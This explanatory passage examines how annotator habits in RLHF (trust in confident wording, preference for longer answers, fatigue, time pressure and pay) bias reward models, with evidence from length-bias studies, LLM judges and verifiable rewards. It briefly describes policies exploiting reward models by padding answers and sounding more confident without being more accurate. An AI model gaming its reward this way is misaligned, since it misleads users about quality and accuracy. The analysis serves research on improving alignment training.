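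In conversation, it is reasonable to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Grice's cooperative principle requires speakers to have reasons for what they say, and a person who is confidently wrong may lose other people's trust. The crowdworkers seem to have applied this habit to texts whose confidence came from a hidden instruction. Their pay may also have contributed. They were told to look facts up but received a fixed sum for each pair of answers, so checking reduced their hourly earnings.

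A model trained on such judgements could come to sound more confident without becoming more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found some signs of this in Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF. Its answers sounded more assertive than those of other models with similar quality scores. But the models differed in other ways too, so the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

### Longer answers

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose annotators see pairs of equally good answers and pick the longer one 55% of the time. The reward model that best fits these choices gives the longer answer an advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A person would hardly notice this preference in her own choices, but a policy that maximises the reward will choose the longer answer every time, and will keep writing more as long as that increases the reward.

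Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from answer length. They trained a model on each of three sets of preferences, then trained it again with a reward that depended only on how close each answer came to a target length. The win rates in the table show how often each model beat the version from before this training.

| Data | Who or what chose the better answer | Average length before and after standard training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, standard reward | Win rate, length only |
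|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Annotators | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | Votes on a question-and-answer site | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | Automatic, from the prompts that produced the answers | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Language models simulating annotators chose the winners, and they may favour longer answers themselves. But they didn't judge on length alone, since picking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model won only 48% of the time. The length-only reward may have worked partly because standard training also penalises a policy for moving too far from the original model, which discourages padding with nonsense.

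Singhal and colleagues trace the problem to the reward models, which turned a slight imbalance in the preferences into a strong bias toward longer answers. On the WebGPT data, the reward model had learned mostly to favor length. Its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, when the researchers balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often.

A developer can't simply remove the effect of length, because people often have good reason to prefer a longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that thorough explanations with evidence tend to be longer and users sometimes ask for more detail. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), two common corrections made reward models less sensitive to length but worse at predicting people's preferences overall. On requests where length mattered, the failure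 rate more than doubled.

Developers have known about the problem for some time. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a paper on the Chinese model ChatGLM, reports that people tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers. The model's developers responded by balancing the comparisons according to the difference in length. This treats the preference as a fault in the data and doesn't address why an annotator might choose the longer answer, for instance because she has no time to check whether the extra paragraphs are true.

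### Tiredness, time pressure and pay

We know much less about the effects of fatigue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the influences on annotators' judgements, alongside expertise, culture, instructions and interface design. The book draws on a 2023 survey of RLHF's limitations by Casper and colleagues. Kaufmann and colleagues add that fatigue can make a person's reliability depend on the order of the questions. These are good reasons to look for an effect, but they don't establish its size.

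*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to check whether labels shift as an annotator's state changes during the work, and whether the shift survives into the trained model. Suppose an annotator judges cookery questions in the morning and medical questions in the afternoon, when she is tired and tends to pick whichever answer looks tidier. The reward model could learn that neat formatting matters especially in medicine. The labels alone would not distinguish this from a real preference, but a record of when she made each choice might.

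*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that hurried annotators may rely on superficial features. It recommends realistic time limits, checks on unusually fast answers, and pay that doesn't penalise people for thinking. It also warns that when unsure annotators have to give a rating, it may not reflect any preference.

Public evidence on working conditions is mixed and incomplete. In a voluntary, anonymous survey of InstructGPT's annotators, 17 of the 19 who replied said their pay was fair, all 19 were glad to have done the work, and six found it repetitive. But OpenAI ran the survey, and about half of the annotators didn't reply. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI through a contractor. Their job was different from that of InstructGPT's annotators, because they were helping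 to build a filter for toxic text rather than comparing answers.

### Doing without annotators

Collecting more labels reduces only random mistakes, and it can make a consistent bias worse. If annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers in 55 of 100 cases, this could easily be chance. If they do so in 5,500 of 10,000 cases, a reward model trained on their choices is likely to learn to score longer answers higher. This weakens the argument that developers were right not to invest more in their annotators because larger datasets and automatic feedback would solve the problem more cheaply.

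A developer can also have a language model judge the answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers against a written list of principles. The model doesn't get tired, and anyone can read the principles and object to them. Anthropic used this method to make its model less harmful, but still relied on people to judge which answers were helpful.

But replacing annotators doesn't necessarily remove their biases. No person chose between the answers in the RLCD data. Instead, a model wrote one answer to a prompt that encouraged a good reply and another to a prompt that encouraged a bad one, and the researchers labelled the first as better. A reward model trained on this data still strongly favoured long answers, and balancing the data barely changed this. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites research in which language models acting as judges favoured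 long answers, though not in the same way as people do. A developer who switches to such a judge may therefore replace one bias with a less familiar one.

Automatic checks go further by rewarding the policy if a maths answer is correct or a program passes its tests, however confident or long-winded the answer is. DeepSeek relied heavily on such rewards to train R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. For more general requests, it still used reward models of people's preferences.

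How far such checks can replace annotators depends on what people ask for. In OpenAI's sample of customer requests for InstructGPT, about 57% were for brainstorming or open-ended writing, which have no correct answer to check. About 18% were for classification or answering questions. These figures are from before ChatGPT, and people now use language models much more for programming, where tests can check the code. But tests can't measure whether a condolence letter is tactful. Somebody also has to write the tests, and an error in a test will train the policy toward the wrong behavior, just as an annotator's error would.

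### Whether better annotation improves the model

Developers still pay annotators, but they now also use automatic checks, judgements by language models and, as in the GPT-4o update of 2025, ratings from users. Recent advice on working with annotators is mostly about quality control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends expert labels, regular audits and calibration tasks, which can show whether an annotator's standards have drifted. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies how to monitor and pay annotators so that they have a reason to work carefully. It cites several studies in which mislabelled comparisons made the trained models noticeably worse.

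There is good evidence that changing the task can change the labels. In the summarisation project, taking the majority of three annotators' choices raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had first checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. A developer who wants overall scores to reflect factual accuracy could therefore ask annotators to check for factual errors first.

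There is less evidence that better labels lead to better language models. Leaving out the annotators with the lowest agreement didn't help in the summarisation project. In one experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, training people made their answers fit the preference model better but made the learned reward worse. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called for more research on how instructions and interfaces affect the labels and, through them, the model's behaviour. CueFlik's designers could test this quickly because each user trained her own small classifier. For a language model, a developer would have to train one model on many quick labels and another on fewer careful ones at the same total cost, then have someone with enough time to check the facts judge the results.
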